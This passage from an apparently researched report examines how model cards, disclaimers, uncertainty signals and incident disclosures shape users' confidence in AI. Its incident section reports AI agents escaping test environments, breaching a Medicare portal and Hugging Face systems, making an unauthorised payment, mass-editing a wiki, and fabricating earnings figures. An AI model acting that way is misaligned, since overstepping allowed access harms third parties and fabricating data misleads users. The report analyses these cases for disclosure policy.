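| 65 compliance experts | 3.59 | 2.31 | 7 min 24 s | 9 min 55 s |
| 105 members of the public | 2.92 | 1.91 | 5 min 26 s | 6 min 34 s |

These large differences show that people can use a short document to argue a case. But there was no right answer about whether to support the system. The raters rewarded emails that were specific, took a clear position and mentioned risks, benefits and mitigations. The card has separate headings for risks, benefits and mitigations, so copying a point from each would have helped. Someone who badly misjudged how often the checkout recognises the wrong customer could still have written an email that scored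 five points.

Labels are even shorter. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 practitioners labels for two image-recognition models. The labels were based on the energy labels on household appliances. The practitioners generally liked them, and one compared the experience to shopping for a washing machine, provided that the label was true. Most had trained models themselves, and all had volunteered for a study of AI labels, so ordinary users may be less interested.

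Experiments on whether labels raise trust have had mixed results. Fischer and colleagues cite one in which trust labels made users trust AI more, and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, that found no evidence of this. Labels may matter most for systems people already consider moderately trustworthy, which could explain the difference. The interviews provide only opinions on certificates. Interviewees said trust depended partly on the issuer's credibility, and they disagreed about whether developers should certify themselves or leave it to an outside body.

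Greater trust is an improvement only if people trusted the system too little. Suppose one system is right 95% of the time and another 60%, and users expect 80% from both. Their expectations are off by 15 and 20 points, an average of 17.5. If a trust label raises both expectations to 90%, they are off by 5 and 30 points, and the average is still 17.5. A useful label would raise confidence in the better system and lower it in the worse one.

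An experiment could test this by giving people documents for two systems of known reliability and asking them how many of 100 stated tasks each system would get right. None of these studies did this. The impact card improved people's arguments, the short model card improved their understanding, and the label experiments measured trust.

### What European law requires, and who may read it

The European Union's AI Act makes some documentation compulsory, but most of it isn't for the public. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, including information on how it tested the model, and provide it to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request. The developer must also give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. The only document the article requires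 the developer to publish is a summary of the model's training content.

Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with these duties. The code includes a standard documentation form, which marks which entries are for the AI Office, which are for national authorities and which are for companies building on the model. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing the information but doesn't require it.

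The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, come closer to what a user needs. Article 13 requires developers to supply instructions that state the level of accuracy users can expect and any known circumstances that could affect it. These instructions go to the "deployer", which is usually an employer or public body. A recruiter may therefore never see the accuracy figures, even though their company has them. Someone who asks a general chatbot about a rental contract has no right to such figures.

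Some organisations that use high-risk systems must also assess how those systems affect people's rights. Bogucka and colleagues expect the main readers of impact reports to be market regulators, affected people, independent experts and civil society groups.

Companies that signed the code scored slightly higher on the transparency index than those that didn't, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. Wan and colleagues don't show that signing caused the difference. Companies that already disclosed more may have been more willing to sign.

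### Experts, journalists and business buyers

Defenders of long cards can reply that ordinary users don't need to read them. Most drivers don't read their car's crash-test report, but they benefit because engineers, journalists and fleet buyers do. If the same is true of AI, a 200-page card read by a thousand experts could help users more than a two-page card written for everyone.

Specialists do read the cards. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the research centre Simula compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google, to judge how transparent and verifiable the documents were rather than how good the models were. Mowshowitz disputes parts of the latest card, under headings such as "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

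Outside readers also notice when a card is missing. Google was late with the card for its Gemini 2.5 model, and Stanford HAI reports that British lawmakers questioned the delay because the company had publicly committed to releasing such documents. This pressure can improve what developers publish even if users never hear about it.

What reaches users is less clear. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article about the June 2026 models, passed on Anthropic's warning that its safeguards are imperfect and can hinder performance unnecessarily. It also noted that the company had not disclosed the number of parameters, the architecture, or the training data and methods. This might change which model a subscriber chooses, but it would not help them decide which answers to check. The commentary on the 5.1 card is meant to be broadly readable, but it assumes some familiarity with system cards and advises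 confused readers to ask an AI model.

Intermediaries can also pass on a developer's mistakes. Anthropic published the June card on the 9th and corrected it on the 11th. One correction was to the effort setting at which the model did best on Vending-Bench, originally listed as "max". A reviewer who wrote on launch day could have recommended the wrong setting, and most of that reviewer's readers will never see the changelog.

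Business buyers may be the most promising way to get the information in model cards and system cards to users, because one informed buyer can decide which tool thousands of employees use and what they must check. Companies that sell to businesses have higher transparency scores, which is consistent with this, but the scores don't show that buyers read the documents or tell their staff what's in them.

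This route also spreads misleading figures as widely as accurate ones. A hospital that had carefully read the documentation for Epic's sepsis model could still have given its clinicians too much confidence in the alerts, because the documentation reported an AUC well above what the Michigan researchers later measured for early warnings. The published figure gave outside researchers a claim to test, but by then clinicians were already using the model.

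## Whether warnings and uncertainty shown in the product correct users' confidence

Few users may open a system card, but every chatbot user sees what appears on the screen with the answer. Products can warn users there with a fixed disclaimer, which is the same for every answer, or with a risk explanation, which describes kinds of failure such as invented citations. They can also show an uncertainty signal that varies by answer, such as "I'm not sure, but" at the start of some answers or a percentage beside each one.

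Zhou and colleagues report that popular products still rely largely on generic disclaimers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* quotes ChatGPT's fixed disclaimer: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Google's Gemini has a similar line. Many chatbots also link to sources, and models sometimes express uncertainty in their answers.

### What each device can change

A disclaimer can correct a user's average confidence, but like a figure for the system's overall success rate, it doesn't help the user tell right answers from wrong ones. This holds even for a user who already rates some answers above others. Let f(u) be the user's confidence in an answer after reading the disclaimer, if it was u before. As long as the disclaimer doesn't change the order of the ratings, a right answer with confidence u⁺ outranks a wrong one with confidence u⁻ afterwards only if it did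 so before:

$$f(u^{+})>f(u^{-})\iff u^{+}>u^{-}$$

AUC depends only on these comparisons, so it doesn't change. A disclaimer may still help indirectly, by prompting users to read more closely or look things up, but it doesn't show which answers need checking. It also reaches users who already underestimate the system, and lowering their confidence further makes their calibration worse.

A risk explanation can do more, because users can match it to their own questions. If the legal chatbot described earlier carried a notice that it often gets local rent rules wrong, the tenants' adviser could come close to the AUC of 0.70 that a published breakdown would allow. But the notice applies equally to all 350 of the adviser's questions about local rules, so it doesn't help the adviser tell the 147 wrong answers from the right ones, and the adviser's AUC among those questions is still 0.5.

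Only a signal that varies between answers can help identify which of the 350 are wrong. Suppose the chatbot flags 60% of the wrong answers as uncertain and 20% of the right ones. If the adviser trusts unflagged answers more, AUC among the local questions is ½(1 + 0.80 − 0.40) = 0.70. An adviser who checked 100 of these answers would find about 42 errors by picking at random and about 68 by picking from the flagged ones.

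There is some evidence that disclaimers lower confidence. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which statements about a chatbot's limitations reduced excessive trust. But many users already know that AI makes mistakes. In Villavicencio and colleagues' own study, many participants gave this as their reason for checking answers, even in the group that saw no uncertainty information. The researchers recruited people with degrees and gave them an on-screen search panel, so other users may be less careful.

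### Explaining the risks of AI health advice

Zhou and colleagues tested whether risk explanations work better than the standard disclaimer. In their preregistered experiment with 500 American adults, 116 people saw only the disclaimer "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card described a risk, showed a health conversation in which it occurred, and explained what was wrong with the AI's reply. The cards covered either the risks of language models in general or those specific to health, and half of the versions also explained why language models fail in these ways.

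All participants then read the same five conversations, about diabetes, depression, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating, with replies that GPT-5.2 had written in January 2026. Afterwards they rated 11 statements about trust, including one about whether they would feel comfortable acting on the AI's information. They also answered a single question about how confident they were in deciding when and whether to use AI for health information.

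The table gives each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, with its 95% confidence interval.

| Comparison | Trust | Confidence about when to rely on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Any cards, compared with the disclaimer alone | −0.45 (−0.66 to −0.24) | −0.14 (−0.35 to 0.07) |
| Health-specific cards, compared with general ones | −0.26 (−0.46 to −0.05) | 0.06 (−0.14 to 0.27) |
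| Cards with an explanation of causes, compared with cards without | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) | −0.06 (−0.27 to 0.14) |

Average trust was 3.13 on a five-point scale with the disclaimer alone and 2.73 with the cards. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones. The effect of explaining causes is doubtful because it fell just short of significance in the main test (p = 0.07). None of the versions made people more confident about when to rely on AI.

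The effects differed by AI literacy, which the researchers scored from 0 to 2 with two factual questions. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and were most confident about when to rely on them. The cards reduced trust most in this group, bringing their trust closer to that of better-informed people. The cards increased confidence about when to rely on AI only among people with high AI literacy, and reduced it among people who dislike effortful thinking.

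These differences between groups come from exploratory analyses involving at least ten tests. After a correction for that many tests, the link between AI literacy and confidence (p = 0.001) would remain significant, but the other two differences (p = 0.033 and p = 0.019) would not.

Zhou and colleagues had hoped the cards would make people more confident in deciding when to rely on AI, but people who are confident and wrong about this should become less confident. The experiment didn't record whether anyone's decisions were right, so it can't show whether reliance improved. The trust score also covered honesty, goodwill and willingness to share personal details, so it isn't a measure of confidence in the AI's accuracy. Every group saw some kind of warning, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of the standard disclaimer alone.

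The cards' effect also depended on what people wanted from the AI. The cards shifted preferences from chatbots towards web search for medical questions and for advice on living with an impairment. They made no clear difference for companionship, where every group preferred chatbots. A warning about factual errors probably matters less to someone who mainly wants company.

Participants' comments help explain why the cards didn't make decisions easier. Many people concluded that they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. Others doubted the examples, and one wrote that the AI "gives substantially worse responses than any I have used". That objection is reasonable because the cards showed what failures look like but not how often they occur, so a reader couldn't tell whether the system was right 60% or 99% of the time.

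Zhou and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably estimate how often a prompt leads to harm, because people can ask a chatbot anything. This is a good argument against giving a single figure for harm. But a developer can measure how often a model correctly answers a specific kind of question, such as whether two common drugs are safe to take together, and could print that figure on the card.

### Hedges in the first person

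A model can easily signal uncertainty by adding a few words of hedging to its answer. Kim, Liao and colleagues tested such hedges in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), with 404 American crowdworkers in September 2023. The participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could search the web. Three of the four groups also saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, which were right on four of the questions. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

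| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges reduced agreement and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, which could be due to chance.

Because the AI was right on half of the questions, these figures also give a rough estimate of overreliance and underreliance. If people accept a share a of right answers and b of wrong ones, they agree with the AI (a + b)/2 of the time and answer correctly (a + 1 − b)/2 of the time. Therefore

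$$a=\text{agreement}+\text{accuracy}-\tfrac{1}{2},\qquad b=\text{agreement}-\text{accuracy}+\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

By this estimate, first-person hedges cut acceptance of wrong answers from about 67% to 52%. People rejected very few right answers with or without hedges (about 2% and 5%). These figures are approximate because the percentages in the table are estimates from a statistical model. But Kim and colleagues also attribute the gain in accuracy to less overreliance, based on an exploratory analysis.

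The hedges did not indicate which answers were wrong, because the researchers assigned them at random. People in the first-person group were right about as often on hedged answers (75.7%) as on unhedged ones (73.6%). This suggests that the hedges made people more careful in general, as an unusually effective disclaimer would. The hedges also made people less willing to use the system, with ratings of 2.91 on a five-point scale compared with 3.25 in the group that saw no hedges.

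Extra caution helped because the AI was wrong half the time. People without AI did best, and first-person hedges only raised AI users to about that level. With a system that is right 95% of the time, random hedges would mostly lead people to check correct answers.

The exact wording of an expression of confidence can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports these reliance rates for answers introduced by different phrases: 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". These are all multiples of 4%, so each probably comes from about 25 judgements. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance, although the difference between 4% and 96% is too large for that.

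### Sources, explanations and contradictions

The material that accompanies a particular answer can also give users evidence about it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each participant saw AI answers with and without a short explanation, and with and without three links to sources. Half of the answers were wrong.

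| What came with the answer | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.8% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 21.8% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 26.6% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 20.1% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Accuracy was low because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the AI's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. Explanations reduced underreliance but increased overreliance, while sources without explanations reduced both. With both sources and an explanation, people accepted nearly as many wrong answers as with neither.

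Participants opened a link for only about a quarter of the answers that had links, though 45 people said they had gone against the AI when a source contradicted it. But on questions the AI got wrong, adding sources to a bare answer raised people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, even though most of those final answers were still wrong.

The links in this experiment were real and relevant, and generally led to accurate information. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation of AI search engines that often found inaccurate sources and unsupported statements. Links that unreliable could raise users' confidence without helping them catch errors.

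Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and none of those for right answers did. For example, the explanation for the wrong answer about Brazil put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which would give Brazil about half of the continent's people, not two-thirds. People relied less on wrong answers with contradictory explanations than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none. Because there were only three, the particular questions may account for some of the difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that products highlight such contradictions, which would give users a signal that varies with the answer and that they can verify themselves.

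### Scores for answers, arguments and words

Villavicencio and colleagues compared three ways of showing model confidence. Their 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was right on four of them. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each. A third saw uncertain words highlighted in red, and a fourth saw no information about uncertainty. Everyone could open links and search the web.

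| What participants saw | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 17.3% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 23.4% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A score for each argument | 18.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Highlighted words | 11.4% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy, but the study could have missed a modest benefit. Each group gave 384 answers, so a difference in accuracy between two groups has a margin of error of about 7 points.

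The displays did change people's behaviour. Highlighted words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Users accepted both right and wrong answers more often, possibly because they took the unmarked words as confirmed. People who saw scores for each argument checked less. They clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They didn't accept more answers, so they may have studied the diagram instead of checking elsewhere.

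The researchers left the model's scores uncorrected because they wanted to test the kind of signal that current systems could provide. Some participants noticed that the AI's certainty "did not always match the quality of its answers". The results are therefore evidence against displaying an older model's raw scores, but more accurate scores might have helped.

### When the signal itself is wrong

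A misleading signal can leave users worse off than no signal. Suppose a system gets 70 of 100 answers right, and a wrong action is again five times as bad as a check, so the user should accept an answer only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. The product can sort the answers into two groups of 50, one with 47 right answers and the other with 23. The table shows the total loss, counted in checks, for a user who believes the scores.

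| Scores shown for the two groups | What the user does | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (the user knows the overall 70%) | Checks all 100 | 100 |
| 94% and 46%, the true rates | Accepts 50 and checks 50 | 3 × 5 + 50 = 65 |
| 98% and 85% | Accepts all 100 | 30 × 5 = 150 |

The inflated scores separate right from wrong answers as well as the true ones do, with an AUC of 0.79 for both. They do harm because the inflated score, 85%, is above the user's threshold, while the true score, 46%, is below it.

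Measurements published in 2026 show that models often overstate their confidence. The 11 models tested in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reported 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. To test how difficulty affects confidence, the researchers gave the models a person's sex and an age the person had reached. The models guessed the age at death and stated the probability that the guess was close enough. American life tables provided the true probability.

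The models reported 34.2% confidence on average when the guess had to be within one year, but the true probability was 9.6%. When it only had to be within 20 years, they reported 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. Their confidence changed too little with difficulty, so a display based on it would understate the risk of error most on the hardest questions.

Reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.04 on this test, compared with 0.15 for the others. All 11 models came out in 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

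Some of the overconfidence comes from the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared six open-weight models before and after this training. On exam questions, their average accuracy rose from 68% to 73% once they answered in chat format, but calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.22.

Models report more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user proposes it. Across the six trained models, the difference averaged 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked. A product could get better-calibrated confidence scores by passing the answer back to the model as though the user had proposed it, which reduces the average calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26.

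Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, found that the language of reasoning traces doesn't reliably reflect the model's confidence. They rated the decisiveness of the wording from 0 to 1. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.67 on legal questions and 0.68 on expert questions, but it answered 76% of the legal questions correctly and only 6% of the expert ones. Someone who judged its answers by how sure the reasoning sounded would have trusted both sets about equally.

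The same word may also express different levels of uncertainty when a model uses it than when a person does. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled human ratings of 115 expressions, from "impossible" at 0 to "definite" at 0.99. They found that models often use words like "possible" when they are much less uncertain than a person using the same word would be. When interpreted as people would read them, the models' expressions separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where they did worse than chance because wrong answers tended to sound more confident than right ones.

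### Training models to state their confidence

Developers can train a model to state more accurate probabilities. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, had a model answer factual questions and state its confidence p in each answer. They gave it a reward of 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the answer's true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

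$$q(2p-p^2)-(1-q)p^2=q^2-(p-q)^2,$$

which is highest when p equals q. Unlike a score that only counts right answers, this reward gives the model a reason to report doubt.

Training cut the model's calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while its accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The trained model's confidence also helped to separate right from wrong answers, as its Brier score of 0.17 shows. The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. A model that reported 35.8% every time would also have a low calibration error, but its Brier score would be 0.358 × 0.642 = 0.23.

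Training also made the kind of error most likely to mislead users much rarer. The share of the model's errors that were strongly overconfident, meaning wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence, fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at answers whose wording happened to match the model's confidence, people judged those answers more accurately, so users would probably benefit from confidence scores like the trained model's.

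Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker of doubt while reasoning, so that the system could look up facts before answering. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. If a product showed these markers, about two in five wrong answers would still have none. Users who had learned to rely on the markers might check those answers less than they do now.

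## What disclosing incidents tells users

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Unlike disclaimers and uncertainty signals, which concern possible failures, an incident report describes a failure that happened. Users can learn from it that a certain kind of failure is possible, but they can't learn how often the system gets their own requests right, even from a long list of incidents.

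On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. It then set up a web page for cases of misalignment, in which a model does something its developer didn't authorise and wouldn't have wanted. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases on the page by 16 October. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

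### How an incident becomes public

The best-documented case is the breach of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reported the government's announcement on 24 September.

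| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending breached the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff noticed the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the vulnerability | 88 |
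| 19 September | The prime minister's office learned of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The breach was in the news | 97 |

More than half of the delay may have passed before OpenAI knew about the breach, which it found in a review of billions of test and training runs. OpenAI then took another four weeks to write to the agency, and used an inbox meant for tips from the public. It told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

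Here the victim made the incident public, but only after learning of it from the developer. The delay can be just as long when developers publish incidents themselves. On 26 June, a model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family made an unauthorised payment from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet during a test. According to Forlini, OpenAI discovered the payment in September and disclosed it in mid-October, about 16 weeks after it was made.

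Anthropic took even longer to find one of its four cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three on 30 July, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts. In August, staff gathering material for METR noticed a group of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

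Outsiders can publish an incident that a developer has decided not to disclose. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a German-language coding wiki, reportedly making more than 15,000 edits from mid-May onwards. Researchers documented the activity, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had known about it for weeks. OpenAI replied that it had chosen not to disclose the case because it resembled others it had already shared. The researchers' findings became public within about four months of the first edits. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 9 September that the agents had reached other sites too.

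Government bodies can also find incidents in their own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet.

Incident databases are usually the last to report an incident, because they collect cases that others have already published. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an entry in an automated news monitor, appeared on 31 July, ten days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. It groups several cases under one heading, with an AI-written summary.

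OpenAI has since set itself deadlines for disclosing incidents. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, usually those involving other organisations, will take longer, so the Medicare breach would probably have had no fixed deadline. The deadlines also don't shorten the weeks or months before anyone notices an incident.

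### What one case can teach a user

Many of these cases involved internal models or models in training and testing, not products that customers were using. In its four cases, Anthropic had removed the safeguards that come with its released models and told Claude to attack a target. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

Some cases are still useful to ordinary users. Fried and Sabin describe one in which an OpenAI model couldn't retrieve earnings data and made the figures up. A financial analyst who reads this has good reason to check any figure an agent supplies against its source.

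The Medicare breach is more relevant to someone deciding what an agent may connect to. It gives an accountant no reason to change how many misread invoices they expect. Suppose a system answers one question per session, is right 80% of the time, and causes one incident in every ten million sessions. It gives two million wrong answers for each incident. Halving the incident rate would be well worth doing, but no user could detect the difference in the answers they receive.

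Early accounts can also be wrong about the cause. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures. The test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, and Claude appeared to believe that its targets were part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they had acted recklessly. It said it had made such strong claims in July partly because it wanted to disclose quickly. Someone who read only the July account would have known about the faulty test setup but not the more worrying finding about the models.

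### Why counts don't give reliability

Suppose system A has 30 incidents in 3 billion sessions and system B has 5 in 50 million. A has six times as many incidents, but its rate is one per 100 million sessions, compared with one per 10 million for B. A newspaper that ranked the two by number of incidents would put them in the wrong order. The difference in rates is unlikely to be due to chance, even though B has only five incidents. The 95% confidence interval for B runs from about 3 to 23 per 100 million sessions, while A's runs from 0.7 to 1.4.

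These rates assume that both developers find and publish every incident. If B's developer does but A's publishes only one in 20, then A really had 600 incidents, or 20 per 100 million sessions, which is twice B's rate. The order reverses whenever the share of incidents that become public is less than a tenth as high for A as for B. Write S for the number of sessions, h for the rate of incidents per session, d for the share that somebody detects and r for the share of those that somebody reports. The published count is then, on average,

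$$C=S\,h\,d\,r.$$

A user would want to know h, but usually only C is public.

The number of incidents a company reports depends partly on how much it looks. Anthropic's total rose from three to four after its second search because the company looked at more transcripts, while its models' behaviour in January stayed the same. OpenAI has extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, so it may well find more cases next year even if its models behave better. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list based mostly on public reports, warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

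Even when a developer discloses every incident, the incident rate depends on which total it uses as the denominator. Anthropic's first three incidents comprised six test runs, or about 4 per 100,000 of the 141,000 transcripts in its first search. All four incidents comprised seven runs, or about 1.5 per 100 million of the 481 million transcripts in the wider search. The first rate is nearly 3,000 times the second, and neither applies to a customer using Claude for a task such as editing a letter.

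There is also no standard unit for counting incidents. Anthropic counts four attacks on the same target as one incident. One of OpenAI's 19 cases covers 27 summaries in which a model had written improper instructions, and the thousands of edits to the German wiki would also be one case. The dates are unclear too. Forlini puts the earliest of the 19 in January, but Fried and Sabin say that one of the six that OpenAI published on 16 September happened the previous October. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which accompanied those six, describes them as behaviour observed in the last six months. Perhaps OpenAI was counting from when it noticed the behaviour.

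The best-known annual figure has all of these problems. Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. That increase is equally compatible with a fall or a rise in the number of incidents per use. If people used AI twice as much in 2025, and detection and reporting each improved by 10%, the rate per use fell by about 36%. If use grew by only 20% and reporting fell by 20%, the rate rose by about 62%.

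The database depends heavily on what journalists cover. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, calls it a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. Human editors review the submissions, and coverage favours English-language media and prominent cases. The OECD's automated monitor, which scans news in many languages, counted 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the database recorded in all of 2025. Editors also add cases to past years, so the counts of 233 and 362 may change.

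Many reported AI incidents aren't failures of reliability. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) mentions a faked video in which Ukraine's president appears to surrender. Stanford HAI gives three examples from 2025. Two are scams that used faked videos of an actor and copies of a shop's website. In such cases the AI may have done what its user wanted. In the third, a real failure, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic messages after an update relaxed its filters.

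A survey in the same chapter relies less on news coverage. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations reported having had an AI incident, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The survey therefore doesn't support a simple claim that incidents are spreading or that nothing has changed. It also includes only incidents that organisations noticed and admitted.

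### What developers must report

Three laws require developers to report some incidents, but mainly to governments. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the most advanced models since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| Law | What to report | To whom | How fast | What the public sees |
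|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or a breach of fundamental rights | National market surveillance authority | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No general duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days | No general duty to publish |
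| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, such as loss of control of a model that causes injury or death | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | Anonymised annual summary from 2027; individual reports are exempt from public-records requests |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Annual report by the office |

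The deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident or establishes that it happened. If a 15-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed the agency. A 72-hour limit would have made the deadline 15 August. Neither limit would have affected the 54 days before 12 August.

These laws probably wouldn't have covered the breach anyway. It injured nobody, and the California law mostly concerns injury, death and catastrophic risk, though it also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* makes a similar point about the EU code of practice, which OpenAI signed. The code has deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents doesn't clearly fit either category.

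Ordinary wrong answers are even further from meeting these definitions. If a chatbot invents a deadline for appealing a parking fine and the user misses the real one, the developer would almost certainly not have to report it. Developers could therefore comply fully with all three laws without reporting the most common failures.

Developers' voluntary disclosures have similar omissions. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* used more than 150 sources to review how 13 organisations document the effects of their models. It rated progress on reporting incidents and policy violations as "moderate" among the leading organisations and "limited" among the rest. It found that companies voluntarily share some security incidents but often overlook broader harms to users and society, and that the public doesn't know how common harms or serious incidents are. Partnership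 on AI also warns that new laws and commitments increasingly favour private disclosure. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on reporting critical safety incidents externally, but those reports could go to a regulator without being shown to users.

### Whether disclosure changed users' confidence

There is little evidence that the 2026 disclosures changed users' confidence. Distrust was already rising before OpenAI's July announcement. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that the share of Americans who did not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. At that pace, it would have reached about 41% by October even without the disclosures, so an October poll showing 41% would not be evidence that they had an effect.

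Other polls have the same problem with timing. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 30% of Americans were angry about AI in August 2026, up from 19% in late 2024, but most of that period came before the disclosures. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before. However, a person can distrust a company's motives and still think its chatbot is usually right.

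Polls from after the disclosures mostly asked about danger and policy. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of respondents were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too fast in an October AP-NORC poll. Someone can hold all these views and still be right to expect ChatGPT to summarise an email correctly.

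In March, Quinnipiac asked how much of the time people could trust information generated by AI, with answers from "almost all of the time" to "hardly ever" (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). This question comes closer to measuring user confidence, and repeating it would show whether answers changed after July. But a poll of all adults could easily miss a real effect. If one user in five heard about an incident and lowered their confidence by 10 points, the average would fall by only 2 points, and a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points on a percentage.

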